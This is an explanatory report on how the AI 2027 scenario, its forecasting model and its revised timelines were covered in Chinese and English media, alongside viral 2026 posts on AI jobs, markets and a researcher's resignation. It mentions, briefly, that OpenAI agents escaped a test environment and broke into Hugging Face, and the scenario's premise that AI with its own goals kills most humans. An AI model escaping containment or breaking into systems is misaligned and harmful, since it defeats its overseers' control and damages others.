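The scenario initially spread much more slowly in Chinese, even though people in mainland China could open its website without special software. Researchers searched Chinese news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs, mainly for items from April 4 to 7, 2025, and analyzed nine. Most of those with a public view count had tiny audiences. A video walkthrough of the scenario had 105 views, an excerpt from the Patel interview had 844, and a faithful summary on a programmers' site had 24. The researchers found only one full translation, apparently made by an AI model.

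One large exception was a discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, which had 155,480 views, not far below the early total for the Patel interview. Its participants mostly seem to have read the scenario in English. Many objected to the scenario's treatment of China as the antagonist, and some called it half science fiction, perhaps written to influence American policy. The scenario interested some Chinese readers, but nobody brought it to a mass audience in Chinese as Floyd's video later did in English.

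Many of the Chinese versions also left out much of the plot. An article on two major news sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, promised a "doomsday timeline" in its headline, but the timeline omitted China, and with it the theft of the American model and the race that drives the characters to take risks. The excerpt from the Patel interview stopped before the part about competition with China. The researchers suspected that writers were censoring themselves but could not rule out instructions from editors or officials. They also thought the government might have left the website alone because so few people were reading about it. Several items repeated the same wrong page count for the report, which suggests that their writers had copied from one another.

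The comparison shows that an alarming story does not reach a mass audience on its own, but it can't show which missing factor mattered most. Chinese readers saw a weaker version of the plot, and they had less reason to enjoy a story in which their country steals the technology. Nobody with a following like Alexander's promoted the scenario in Chinese, either. The survey gives no readership figures for the two news sites, and it covered only a few days, long before the most popular English-language videos came out.

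### The missing caveats

The video's omissions mattered more because so many people watched it. One critic argued that it should have told viewers how far the forecast depended on its authors' intuitions, and how many experts disagreed. In a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought existing approaches were unlikely to lead to AGI. In another survey, from late 2023, researchers' median dates for AGI were at least 20 years later than the scenario's. Both surveys are now old for this field, but they were recent when the video came out.

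Alexander had cautioned his own readers to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that AI would develop more slowly in about four out of five possible futures. Early in the video, however, Floyd says that the document "predicts the extinction of the human race". He then adds the condition "Unless we make different choices", but doesn't say how likely extinction is.

80,000 Hours said that the video included some criticisms and counterarguments. It had chosen to tell a story because the channel was new and viewers had no reason to trust it yet, and it expected a direct argument that AI could end humanity to require more trust. One reader had the opposite intuition, that specific predictions require more trust than an argument with openly stated assumptions. Both may be right, since people can follow a story without much trust in its source but should have a lot before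 they believe it. Messinger and Floyd later wrote that they had been "circling around the central message" in their first two videos, and they made their third partly to present a complete argument for the danger.

A story can also mislead readers about how fast AI will develop. Roose had warned that a dramatic story may miss more boring outcomes, and one reader wrote an alternative in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay AI into the next decade. Kokotajlo and colleagues agreed that this could happen. They had left such shocks out because each was less likely than not, even though they thought at least one would probably happen. Leaving out all of them tends to make a story move faster than its writers expect events to.

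### Did the modeling lend the story authority?

A computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym published the most detailed criticism in June 2025, after examining the research supplement that forecasts when AI will outperform the best human programmers. The physicist suspected that *AI 2027* spread so well because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous, and argued that the research did not deserve the confidence people placed in it.

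One of the supplement's methods starts from the length of the programming and research tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. In early 2025 the figure was about 15 minutes for tasks that AI got right 80% of the time. The authors assumed that it would keep doubling, and gave about 40% of the weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05, the third about 3.65, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

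4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

On this curve, AI becomes able to do tasks of unlimited length in less than four years, no matter how short the tasks it starts with. Peter Johnson, an online critic, joked that even "a sloth with an abacus" would lead to AGI within a few years. When he replaced the 15 minutes in the code with 15 nanoseconds, the median date for superhuman programming moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

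Kokotajlo and colleagues admitted they had built this part in a "quick-and-dirty way" and promised to make its influence on the results clearer. They replied that nobody should apply the curve to a sloth, because it described a recent trend in capable AI systems. They also said they had relied more on a second method, which estimates how long AI will take to go from succeeding on tests to succeeding in real work. The physicist criticized that method too, and drew six curves that arguably fitted the historical data. Depending on the curve, superhuman programmers would arrive within a year, in about ten years or never.

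Kokotajlo and Lifland paid the physicist $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to correct them, but maintained that superhuman programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility. At first they said the criticism would not move their median date much, but they later conceded that it might. They argued that no better forecast existed and challenged others to produce one. The physicist declined and instead recommended plans that would work under great uncertainty.

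Their disagreement was partly about whether a weak model is better than none. People who plan for AI have to assume something about its timing, and Lifland pointed out that even plans meant to suit many futures require a rough idea of how likely each future is. A commenter on the other side cited Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. Those forecasts were formal and came from an eminent economist, yet people would arguably have been better off without them.

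No experiment has tested whether the modeling made *AI 2027* more persuasive, but its promoters used the research as a credential. 80,000 Hours told its subscribers that the forecasters' views, the research and dozens of wargames made the report worth taking seriously, even for people who rejected some of its claims. Most viewers of a video cannot check such research and can only be impressed that it exists. But publishing the code let Johnson and the physicist find its flaws, and they would have had much less to test in a story without a model.

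The corrections had a far smaller audience than the story. The AI Futures Project, the authors' organization, published an improved model on December 31, 2025, and a post correcting common misunderstandings about its dates in January 2026. Some weeks later, that post had 58 likes on the authors' blog, while the 80,000 Hours video had more than 363,000 on YouTube. Likes on the two platforms are not equivalent, but the gap is so wide that most people who watched the video have probably never seen the corrections.

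## What happens to a conditional scenario when it becomes a headline?

A headline has room for about a dozen words, and editors often save space by cutting the conditions. The darker ending of *AI 2027* amounts to the claim that almost everyone dies in 2030 if AI learns to do its own research in 2027, the leading company decides to race on, and its systems turn out to have goals of their own. In January 2026, several newspapers left out these conditions and reported, roughly, that an expert had postponed the end of the world.

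After the AI Futures Project published an improved forecasting model on New Year's Eve that gave later dates than the scenario, the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Daily Mirror wrote that an expert "reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity", although the new model gives no date for that. Inc, an American business magazine, ran *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), and the article's first sentence gave the month as April. In the scenario, the AI kills almost everyone in only one of the two endings, and this happens in 2030.

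The fourth headline was The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, which went on to mention a "doom timeline". The quoted words came from Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford who had no part in the scenario and told the newspaper that he disagreed with its timeline. He had said AI could be the last technology "if we don't figure out alignment", meaning how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. The headline kept the word "could" but omitted this condition. A short bulletin from The Independent included the condition in its text.

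Smaller outlets also covered Kokotajlo's revised forecast. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking when humanity would end. On the same day, January 7, TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) put the new date at 2030, while Inc and The Independent reported the same revision as 2034.

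### Three kinds of error

AI Futures Project responded on January 27 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which sorted the mistakes into three kinds. It accused the Guardian and the Daily Mirror of all three, Inc of only the first, and The Independent and the Washington Post of the second and third.

The first mistake was to imply that the authors were confident about 2027. They had called the scenario "one of many possible futures" on its front page and said in several places that nobody could name the year with confidence.

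The second mistake is easier to make. It consists of comparing the single most likely year in an old forecast, the mode, with the halfway date in a new one, the median. An invented forecast for AGI shows how far apart the two can be:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% | 5% |
| 2026 | 13% | 18% |
| 2027 | 22% | 40% |
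| 2028 | 14% | 54% |
| Later or never | 46% | |

If no later year has a chance above 22%, 2027 is the mode, or the most likely single year. But this forecaster gives AGI only a 40% chance of arriving before 2028, so they think it probably won't arrive by the end of 2027. The median is the date when the cumulative chance reaches 50%, which takes 10 of the 14 percentage points assigned to 2028. If those 14 points are spread evenly over the year, the median falls in September 2028.

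Suppose the forecaster republishes the table unchanged nine months later. A reporter who remembers "2027" from the first version and reads "median: 2028" in the second will write that the forecaster has pushed AGI back by a year.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028 when the scenario came out in April 2025, and by January 2026 it was December 2030. AI Futures Project treats a bare "2028" as the middle of the year, so the change was about two and a half years. Most of that change was already public, since he had given the end of 2029 as his median in August 2025 and "around 2030" in November. The Independent quoted the November remark as his explanation of a model that came out at the end of December.

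The third mistake was to credit Kokotajlo with the dates that the model's website displayed by default, which reflected Lifland's assumptions. Visitors can change these assumptions, such as how fast AI is improving at programming tasks. Lifland expected slower progress than Kokotajlo did, and his median estimate for the arrival of AGI was January 2035.

The dates on display also differed somewhat from Lifland's own forecast. They were the model's output with every parameter set to its median, which can differ a lot from the median of all the model's possible outcomes. If a project has two stages, each equally likely to take one, two or ten years, the median for each stage is two years, and adding the medians gives four. But only four of the nine possible combinations take four years or less, and the median total is eleven. Lifland also used his judgment to adjust the model's results, putting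 the automation of programming about a year and a half later and AGI about a year and a half earlier.

Inc's readers would have concluded that Kokotajlo had moved his date by seven years, from 2027 to 2034, but these mistakes account for most of that shift. Roughly one year came from comparing a mode with a median, and two and a half were a real change of mind. The remaining three and a half seem to have come from using Lifland's parameters and switching milestones, since 2034 was a date for superintelligence and December 2030 was a date for AGI.

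### The dates move back

Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed direction and moved its forecasters' median dates for AGI to about a year and a half earlier. It was published on April 2 with the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The April figures below are the January figures minus a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
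|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Their main reason was that AI was getting better at programming faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo had thought that the length of tasks AI can complete, as the evaluation group METR measures it, was doubling every five and a half months. He now thought it was doubling every four. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of how long a task AI would need to handle to fully automate programming, from one that takes a person three years to one that takes a year.

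The April change seems to have had far less press coverage than the January one, although nobody has published a count of the stories. The most substantial account was FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by a forecaster whose company had contributed to the original timeline research. It reported that Kokotajlo and Lifland had "snapped back", and moved its author's own forecast from 2032 to 2031. A lack of interest among regular readers of the AI Futures Project blog does not explain the difference in coverage, since the December model had 188 likes there and the April update 165 as of the autumn.

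The January version also kept circulating after the April one. On October 12, 2026, after the authors had twice moved their dates earlier, Voss (2026) still reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had revised his median "from 2027 to 2034". That story appeared on a minor website and proves little about the press in general. But it repeats errors the authors had corrected in January and presents a nine-month-old position as Kokotajlo's current one.

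One plausible explanation is that the January news made a better story. A man known for warning of catastrophe had apparently retreated, which was surprising and reassuring. In April he moved partway back toward a date that most readers had never heard of.

Coverage picked up when the dates became dramatic again. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, which they define as the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. They also put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the author. Their biggest reason was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Until then, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of such a researcher before 2029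 at only 50%.

Two days later a major Chinese news site carried the story, and again the summary was less accurate than the text. The article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026; roughly, "Former OpenAI researcher changes his position"), included the forecast's condition that nobody deliberately slows AI development. But according to its summary line, the forecast had moved forward by five months. Lifland and colleagues had used that figure to describe how much AI was speeding up research, which was five months ahead of the pace in the *AI 2027* story. Their forecast for the superhuman researcher had moved by a year or more, so the error made the change look smaller than it was.

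Defense One, an American publication about the military, covered the wider shift in expert opinion on November 19. The headline of *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) kept a qualification, with superintelligent AI described as something that "may arrive as soon as next year". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he worried that others were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as their baseline rather than as one possibility. Much of his audience reads the forecasts directly, so newspaper headlines cannot be the only reason the qualification gets lost.

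### A year in the title

Critics blame the January coverage on the title and storytelling of *AI 2027*. In November 2025, after Kokotajlo wrote on X that his date was now around 2030, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan complained that most people who hear the title will assume the report predicts something for 2027. He thought the team should rename its project, or at least correct it somewhere more visible than a footnote. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to the storytelling. He compared the scenario to a Netflix thriller and called its narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", a remark The Independent repeated in January.

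The history of the title gives the critics some support. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024, and it stayed there until February 2025, when it moved to 2028, two months before publication. Alexander disclosed the change in the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, but far more people saw the title than read the post. He explained that the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and also because "it would be annoying to change".

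Sympathetic readers made the same mistake as the newspapers. Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Kokotajlo, the lead author, at length for 80,000 Hours, whose video had done much to spread the scenario. The published summary of the interview gives his median when the scenario was published as 2027, a year earlier than the authors' own records show. 80,000 Hours admires the work and had no motive to distort it, so the error suggests that the title was misleading even to people who wanted to get it right.

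The authors replied that they had stated their uncertainty clearly and often. On November 22, 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's front page "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they did not know when AGI would arrive, that 2027 was their most likely year at the time of publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. The January stories still appeared about six weeks after the note. The authors also conceded part of the criticism, calling the confusion of mode and median "tricky" because they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently.

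The blame therefore divides fairly clearly between reporters and authors. Reporters who wrote that the authors had been sure of 2027 overlooked what the front page plainly stated. But the authors bear some of the blame for reporters comparing the wrong two numbers, because they had made those numbers the easiest to find.

No newspaper noticed another ambiguity, which was whether the forecast dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, admitted that this had been unclear. The forecasts' supplementary materials implied that the dates did allow for it, but some of the authors had been assuming the opposite. From then on, all the forecasts assumed that AI would develop as fast as is technically feasible. A government-imposed pause would make the actual dates later without proving these forecasts wrong. Because of the new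 assumption, dates published before and after August 2026 are not strictly comparable.

Even after the condition was settled, the authors left it out of their next big title, as a newspaper editor would. The title of the November post ends with "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The assumption of no deliberate slowdown appears a few paragraphs down, in parentheses, although the authors argue that a slowdown is urgently needed. "Looks like" hedges the claim somewhat, and the authors explained at the top of the post that they were in a hurry.

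The team has also kept putting years in its titles. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes how governments could slow AI development and keep it under control. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) had to begin their summary of Kokotajlo's case by explaining that Plan A is not a prediction.

### Where qualifications get lost

Reporters seldom write their own headlines. At most newspapers an editor writes them, often in several versions for print, search engines and social media. Many websites then test rival versions, as Upworthy did, and keep the one that draws the most clicks. These tests don't measure whether readers come away with the right idea. Most people who see a headline never click on it, so they learn only what is in the headline. It is not publicly known whether any of the four outlets tested its January headline.

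Headline editors are not solely to blame, since the opening sentence of the Inc article was at least as wrong as its headline. Research on health news suggests that much of the exaggeration starts earlier, in press releases. *The Association Between Exaggeration in Health Related Science News and Academic Press Releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the scientific papers they described and the 668 news stories that resulted. A release counted as exaggerated if its claims went beyond the paper's.

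| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the release did | News stories that contained it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation presented as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration, but they mostly passed on what was in the universities' press releases. Exaggerated releases were not clearly more likely to get coverage, so the universities may have gained little from exaggerating. The study could not prove that the releases caused the errors in the news. Press officers and journalists may simply be tempted to overstate the same findings.

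A later trial tested this by changing the press releases. In *Claims of Causality in Health News*, Adams and colleagues (2019) worked with nine British press offices and randomly assigned 312 releases to receive different suggestions. Some were headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, and others were explicit statements about whether the study could show cause and effect. Many press officers ignored the suggestions, and some of the untreated releases were already careful, so the randomized comparison showed only a small difference. When the researchers had suggested careful wording, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% when they had not.

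The gap was much larger, 60% against 32%, between releases that actually used careful wording and those that did not. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the press officers who accepted the advice may have differed from the rest in other ways. The trial found no sign that careful releases got less coverage. But when a release contained an explicit caveat, only about a fifth of the news stories repeated it.

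Unlike AI forecasting, health research gives journalists a finished study against which to check a press release. The writers of the January stories had a website with adjustable settings, a few posts on X and a nine-month-old scenario. If the trial's results carry over to AI forecasting, a caveat is more likely to reach the public when it changes the main claim than when it follows as a separate statement. *AI 2027* came with caveats in a launch post, a footnote and a note on the front page, none of which changed the title.

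## How did single posts in 2026 reach tens of millions of people and unsettle markets?

*AI 2027* reached its largest audience only with the help of a custom website, a newspaper column and a professional video. In 2026, three single posts became national news within days: an essay about jobs, a memo set in an imaginary financial crisis, and a resignation announcement. Only the memo describes a sequence of events, as a scenario does, but all three gave readers an alarming picture of the next few years.

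### An essay that began with Covid

Matt Shumer runs OthersideAI, which makes an AI writing tool. In early February 2026 he posted an essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening". It had 85 million views by the end of the month (Lichtenberg, *The week the AI scare turned real*, 2026), though views count how often a post is displayed rather than how many people read it.

Fortune published a shortened version on February 11 as *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). Shumer asked readers to think back to February 2020, about three weeks before the world changed, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric. He thought AI was now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid.

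His main evidence was his own job. He would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to finished software, which the AI had already tested by clicking through it. He wrote that people in law, finance, medicine and other office work were about to have the same experience, and that the people building AI expected this within one to five years. He also cited a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in that time.

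Shumer's argument is weakest where it extends from software to all other office work. An AI can run a program to see whether it works, but the flaws in a contract may not appear until a dispute years later. For other professions, Shumer relied mostly on anecdotes, such as one about a managing partner at a law firm who uses AI for hours every day. His comparison with Covid is also selective, since people remember the outbreak that became a pandemic better than the ones that faded.

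Shumer later said that even a 20% chance of such disruption would justify the warning. That is a good argument for modest precautions such as building up savings. But it is a much weaker claim than the one he made in Fortune, where he gave no odds, denied that he was making predictions and wrote that the future was "already here". Someone who thinks the chance is 20% has less reason to abandon a law degree than someone who thinks the outcome is certain.

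The essay was easy to pass on. Shumer addressed it to people he knew outside the industry and advised them to pay $20 a month for a good AI model, practice for an hour a day and be careful about new debt. He ended by asking them to share it with someone they cared about. Berger and Milkman had found that newspaper readers e-mailed useful articles more often, and forwarding this one could feel like doing a friend a favor. Shumer also invited readers to follow him on X for advice about new models, so he stood to gain from the attention.

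The essay also fit the news at the time. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people who had publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic or Elon Musk's xAI within a week. By Shumer's account, software companies had lost $1 trillion in market value in one week that month.

The critics included the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who had interviewed two of the *AI 2027* authors the year before. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed that AI could now do long, complex tasks very quickly. They objected that Shumer described a future controlled by a few hundred researchers while boasting that he could build whole apps from a few sentences, which anyone else could now do too. Shumer had by then said that he did not mean to scare people, but Chilson and Frazier replied that an essay that opens with a deadly pandemic is bound to do so. They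 gave examples of people AI had helped, including a father who used it to research his son's illness, but such cases don't show whether AI will also replace office workers.

### A memo from June 2028

On Sunday, February 22, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on Substack, a newsletter platform. James van Geelen founded the firm in 2023, and Alap Shah co-wrote the piece. It takes the form of a memo from June 2028 that looks back on an economic collapse:

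1. Companies replace office staff with AI agents. Profits and share prices rise through late 2026, and the companies spend their savings on more AI.
2. The workers they dismiss belong to a well-paid tenth of the workforce that accounts for over half of discretionary spending. These households cut back, so companies sell less and automate more to protect their profits.
3. Customers write their own programs instead of paying for subscriptions. Software companies can no longer repay their loans, and one of them, Zendesk, defaults in September 2027.
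4. Formerly well-paid borrowers struggle with their mortgages. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, stands 38% below its peak of October 2026.

The memo calls the underlying problem "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches consumers, because machines don't buy anything.

Citrini labeled this a scenario, but the headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* stated it as a forecast, "S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028". The article itself used the words "scenario" and "hypothetical" and explained that the spiral had not yet begun. Lichtenberg (2026) made a similar slip in the body of *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describing a "hypothetical future" in one paragraph and calling it something that "Citrini predicts" in the next.

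The memo's form makes this mistake easy. It recounts its crisis in the past tense and gives unemployment to a tenth of a percentage point, so a sentence quoted without the label looks like a statement of fact. If the memo had made conditional claims instead, an editor would have had to remove the "if" to give the same impression.

A similar forecast had appeared a month earlier with far less effect. Laks Ganapathi, who runs the research firm Unicus, told Lichtenberg that her firm had published a note in mid-January predicting heavy job losses from AI and high unemployment into the second half of 2026. But Citrini had the top finance newsletter on Substack and a record of spotting good investments early in AI and weight-loss drugs, so its first readers already took its advice about what to buy and sell.

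### Did the memo move the market?

On Monday, February 23, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell more than 800 points, or 1.66%. Software shares did especially badly. Lichtenberg wrote that the market had "reacted to the piece". Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously suggested that the dip might have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The economist Paul Krugman wrote in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the memo "may have played a role", but that it is always hard to know why markets move on a particular day.

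Investors had other reasons to sell. Krugman listed several from the same days: the Supreme Court had struck down most of President Trump's tariffs, Trump had responded with steep new ones, and the European Union had suspended consideration of its trade deal with the United States. There were also fears of an American attack on Iran.

The tariff news could explain a fall in the whole market, but it doesn't readily explain why software companies did so badly, since tariffs apply to goods. The losses in software are therefore the best evidence that fear of AI was involved. But software shares had already lost $1 trillion in one week before the memo was written, so Monday's losses may partly have continued that sell-off. A better test would compare the companies the memo names as victims, such as DoorDash and American Express, with similar companies it doesn't mention.

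Investors could have thought the scenario very unlikely and still had reason to sell enough to cause a fall of this size. If they expected to lose 38% of their money in the scenario, raising its probability by 4.4 percentage points would cut the expected value of their shares by 0.044 × 38%, or about 1.7%, which is close to the Dow's fall. The actual increase in probability would have to be somewhat larger, because the memo's 38% fall is measured from a peak that shares had not yet reached.

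Some investors who sold may not have believed the memo. Claudio Irigoyen, an economist at Bank of America, compared the sell-off to a bank run that starts with a false rumor. A depositor who knows that the bank is sound should still withdraw their money if they expect everyone else to, and an investor who thinks a viral memo is nonsense may sell before more nervous investors do. A fall in prices is therefore weaker evidence of what investors believe than it seems.

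The memo probably contributed to Monday's losses, mainly in software, but the evidence doesn't show how much. But when the payments company Block announced later that week, on Thursday, that it was cutting its staff by 40% because of AI, its shares rose nearly 14% the next day. Shumer called the cuts one of the first major examples of AI driving layoffs and told readers to reconsider if they thought they were safe. The rise in Block's shares is consistent with Citrini's memo, in which share prices also climb at first, while companies are saving on wages.

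### The economists reply

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight the same week. He pointed out that forecasters struggle to predict employment two months ahead, yet a hypothetical story on Substack was apparently enough to infer the destruction of jobs years ahead. He then made several arguments, which Lichtenberg reported in detail:

- Job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and daily use of generative AI at work was stable.
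- New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. An AI that improves itself doesn't make companies adopt it at the same speed.
- Replacing office workers would take far more computing power. Heavy demand would make computing more expensive, and companies would stop replacing people once a machine cost more than a worker.
- Higher productivity lowers prices, so people can buy more with the same income. For total spending to collapse, wages would have to collapse and the owners of AI would have to leave their profits unspent.

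The first argument is the weakest, because data from early 2026 cannot refute a story about what more capable AI does by 2028. The last is the strongest, and Krugman reached much the same conclusion. His one exception was that AI could cause a recession if the people and companies that lost out had large debts, because they would have to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. Citrini's story depends on such debts, in the form of software loans and mortgages that fail. Krugman saw no evidence of them, so the disagreement is largely about how much the losers would owe.

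Other commentators thought the gains might take a long time to reach workers. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, cited the "Engels' pause", a period in Britain's industrial revolution when output per person grew while wages stagnated. That precedent suggests that workers can lose out for decades, but not that the whole economy collapses within two years.

### The Martian comparison

Krugman took his title from Orson Welles's radio play of October 30, 1938, which presented H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* as a series of news bulletins about a Martian invasion. According to Krugman, thousands of Americans panicked, packed churches and fled their homes. He argued that the Depression and the approach of war had made listeners ready to believe bad news, and that tariffs and the threat of war had done the same to investors in 2026.

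Krugman repeated the traditional account of the panic, which media historians now think newspapers greatly exaggerated. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow pointed to a ratings survey from that night, in which only about 2% of the households contacted were listening to Welles. Some listeners were frightened, but newspapers turned scattered reports into a story of mass hysteria. They had been losing advertisers to radio, which gave them a motive to portray it as irresponsible.

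Journalists in 2026 also had a reason to favor the more entertaining cause, since "science fiction crashes the market" is a better story than "shares fall amid trade dispute". But the Dow did fall in 2026, and only the reason is in doubt, whereas much of the 1938 panic may never have happened. Another difference is that Welles's frightened listeners mistook fiction for news, while anyone who opened Citrini's memo could see that it was written as if from an imaginary 2028.

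### A resignation in seven posts

Jacob Coxon, 27, had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from large amounts of text. On the evening of September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, this was Coxon's first post on X.

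Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. The blogger paddo (2026) reported in *I Agree With Jacob* that the thread followed 18 minutes after the exclusive, and that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspected that Coxon had also asked safety campaigners in group chats to spread the word. Lambert considered this normal practice and thought that nobody involved, including Coxon, had expected such an enormous response.

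The view count for the first night comes from ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, the count for the next day from Axios' *Scoop*, the count for September 10 from Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026), and the count for September 13 from paddo.

| When | Views of Coxon's first post |
|---|---|
| Overnight, September 8–9 | nearly 76 million |
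| September 9 | over 115 million |
| September 10 | over 150 million |
| September 13 | 169 million |

A typical post on X gets half of its views in about 80 minutes. Coxon's post had less than half of its September 13 view total after a whole night, so it kept reaching new viewers, most likely because of press coverage. He gave interviews to Axios, Wired and Time, and had a Wikipedia article within a day. The singer Sheryl Crow urged people to take him seriously.

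The coverage changed his message in familiar ways. In his most famous sentence, he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within this decade. He was describing what they think is possible, but Forlini's headline made it Coxon's own claim, and TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) presented it as a date when this could happen. A report that Fortune (2026) carried also counted views as people, stating that the posts had reached "more than 100 million people overnight". The sentence appeared further down the thread than the post with 169 million views, so that count doesn't show how many people saw the sentence on X.

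### Why did his warning travel further than others?

People more senior than Coxon had given similar warnings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon with Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI and accused the company of neglecting it when he resigned in May 2024. Leike's post had 6.1 million views, about a twenty-eighth of Coxon's total. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, declared the world "in peril" in a February 2026 letter that got roughly 1 million views. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. People cited his warning for years, but it did not set off a comparable reaction.

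Coxon told Wired that it was "basically a question of timing". OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, so the public had a concrete example of AI out of control. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* noted that OpenAI's own leaders had voiced alarm just days earlier. Lichtenberg also pointed to growing hostility toward data centers. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents did not think building them rapidly was a good thing. But 77% were worried about electricity prices, which have little to do with human extinction, so this hostility is at most evidence of a general distrust of the industry.

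Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because alarming posts about AI already had an audience in February, when Sharma resigned in the same week that Shumer's essay was spreading. In a two-page letter with footnotes, Sharma worried about several crises besides AI and ended with a plan to study poetry. Coxon instead accused two named companies in a few short sentences. Kokotajlo also appeared on Joe Rogan's very popular podcast on the day Coxon resigned, so people who missed one warning could easily hear the other.

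Paddo thought the colleagues who publicly agreed with Coxon made the difference. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, confirmed that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction and that the more senior ones tend to be more worried. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Amodei told CNN a few days later that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

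Support from senior colleagues probably prolonged the story but may not have started it. Axios placed Hubinger's reply on the night of the resignation, while The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* placed it the following day. If the later date is right, tens of millions of views came before any senior colleague had backed the researcher. An earlier Fortune article (2026) suggests that the resignation may also have drawn interest because most such resignations had targeted OpenAI, whereas Anthropic had a reputation as the careful company.

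Coxon's main claim was about what insiders believe, so their agreement was strong evidence for it but much weaker evidence that those beliefs are right. The Next Web pointed out that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, not a measurement, and that many serious researchers put the chance far lower. Lambert added that people at Anthropic and OpenAI work in an atmosphere of almost religious intensity, which would make their shared opinion weaker evidence than the same opinion reached independently. He considered extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he took AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure seriously. Axios' reporters argued instead that it would be reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does.

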